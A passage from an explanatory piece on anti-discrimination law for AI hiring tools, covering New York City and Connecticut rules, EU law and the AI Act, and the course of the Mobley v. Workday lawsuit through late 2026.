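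| Connecticut | Employers may not defend a discrimination claim by pointing to their use of AI | October 2026 |

New York City's audits report selection rates and ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply with the law, though applicants might then use the figure in a disparate impact claim. Fines reach $1,500 per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), which also describes Connecticut's rule as the strictest of its kind in any state.

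### European law

The EU's ban on indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact liability, but it has no four-fifths rule. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Secrecy can count against the employer. In the Danfoss case of 1989, which involved a Danish pay system that employees couldn't understand, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that if women earned less on average, the employer had to prove that the system didn't discriminate. The same reasoning could help an applicant rejected by a model that nobody will explain.

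EU law forbids racial discrimination in employment, education, housing and other services, but its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation apply only to employment. Some national laws go further.

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates how builders develop systems for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and welfare. Article 10 requires them to check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against such biases. It also covers design choices and assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". A builder who uses arrests to represent offending should therefore have to examine that assumption. Article 15 requires builders of systems that keep learning after launch to guard against biased feedback loops. The Act sets no maximum disparity between groups, so whether a disparity is lawful still depends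 mainly on discrimination law.

The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Builders should check the Act's current text before relying on any of these dates.

### Mobley v. Workday

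In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants are suing a company that supplies hiring software, whereas most American lawsuits over biased hiring target employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that Workday's tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Other applicants have joined the case, adding claims of sex discrimination.

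Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false and that its customers have full control over hiring decisions. No court has found that its tools discriminated against anyone.

Title VII covers employers and their agents, so the applicants argue that employers made Workday their agent by letting its software reject people. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin accepted this theory as legally possible. She considered a hypothetical vendor that secretly designed a tool to exclude graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers wouldn't know, so without liability for agents, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. She also rejected any distinction between delegating decisions to software and delegating them to people.

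At that stage, a judge has to assume that the applicants' factual claims are true, so Lin did not find that Workday had made hiring decisions. She rejected a separate theory that Workday is an employment agency, because the applicants hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims continue, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) explains. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

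The rulings in 2026 concerned which claims could continue and what evidence the applicants could get:

- In March, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, notes that she also dismissed a disability claim by an applicant with cancer and asthma, because nothing in the complaint explained how the software could detect those conditions.
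- In May, another judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, report that the judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, but ordered it to produce reports on its own workforce.
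- In June, Lin let claims under California law continue. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, she also revived the disability claim after the applicant alleged that the software could infer illness from medical leave. She rejected an attempt to add a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, which she had not authorized.
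- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, Law360 reports.

The May ruling shows how hard it can be for applicants to run even the basic test described above, because employers hold the applicant data and the vendor can withhold its own tests. Keeping tests confidential may encourage companies to look for problems, but it also lets them advertise that they test for bias without revealing the results.

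In September the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of everyone in the groups they say Workday harmed. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked her to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each employer configures them separately, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the applicants' expert didn't analyze age, because the data in the case don't include it.

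Workday also points out that applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This weakens the inference that a quick rejection must have come from the software. But it is weak evidence about discrimination, because most people who joined the lawsuit had been turned down. A useful comparison would need selection rates by group for all applicants, with and without the features.

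Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. She will decide whether the applicants can sue as groups, not whether Workday's software discriminates.
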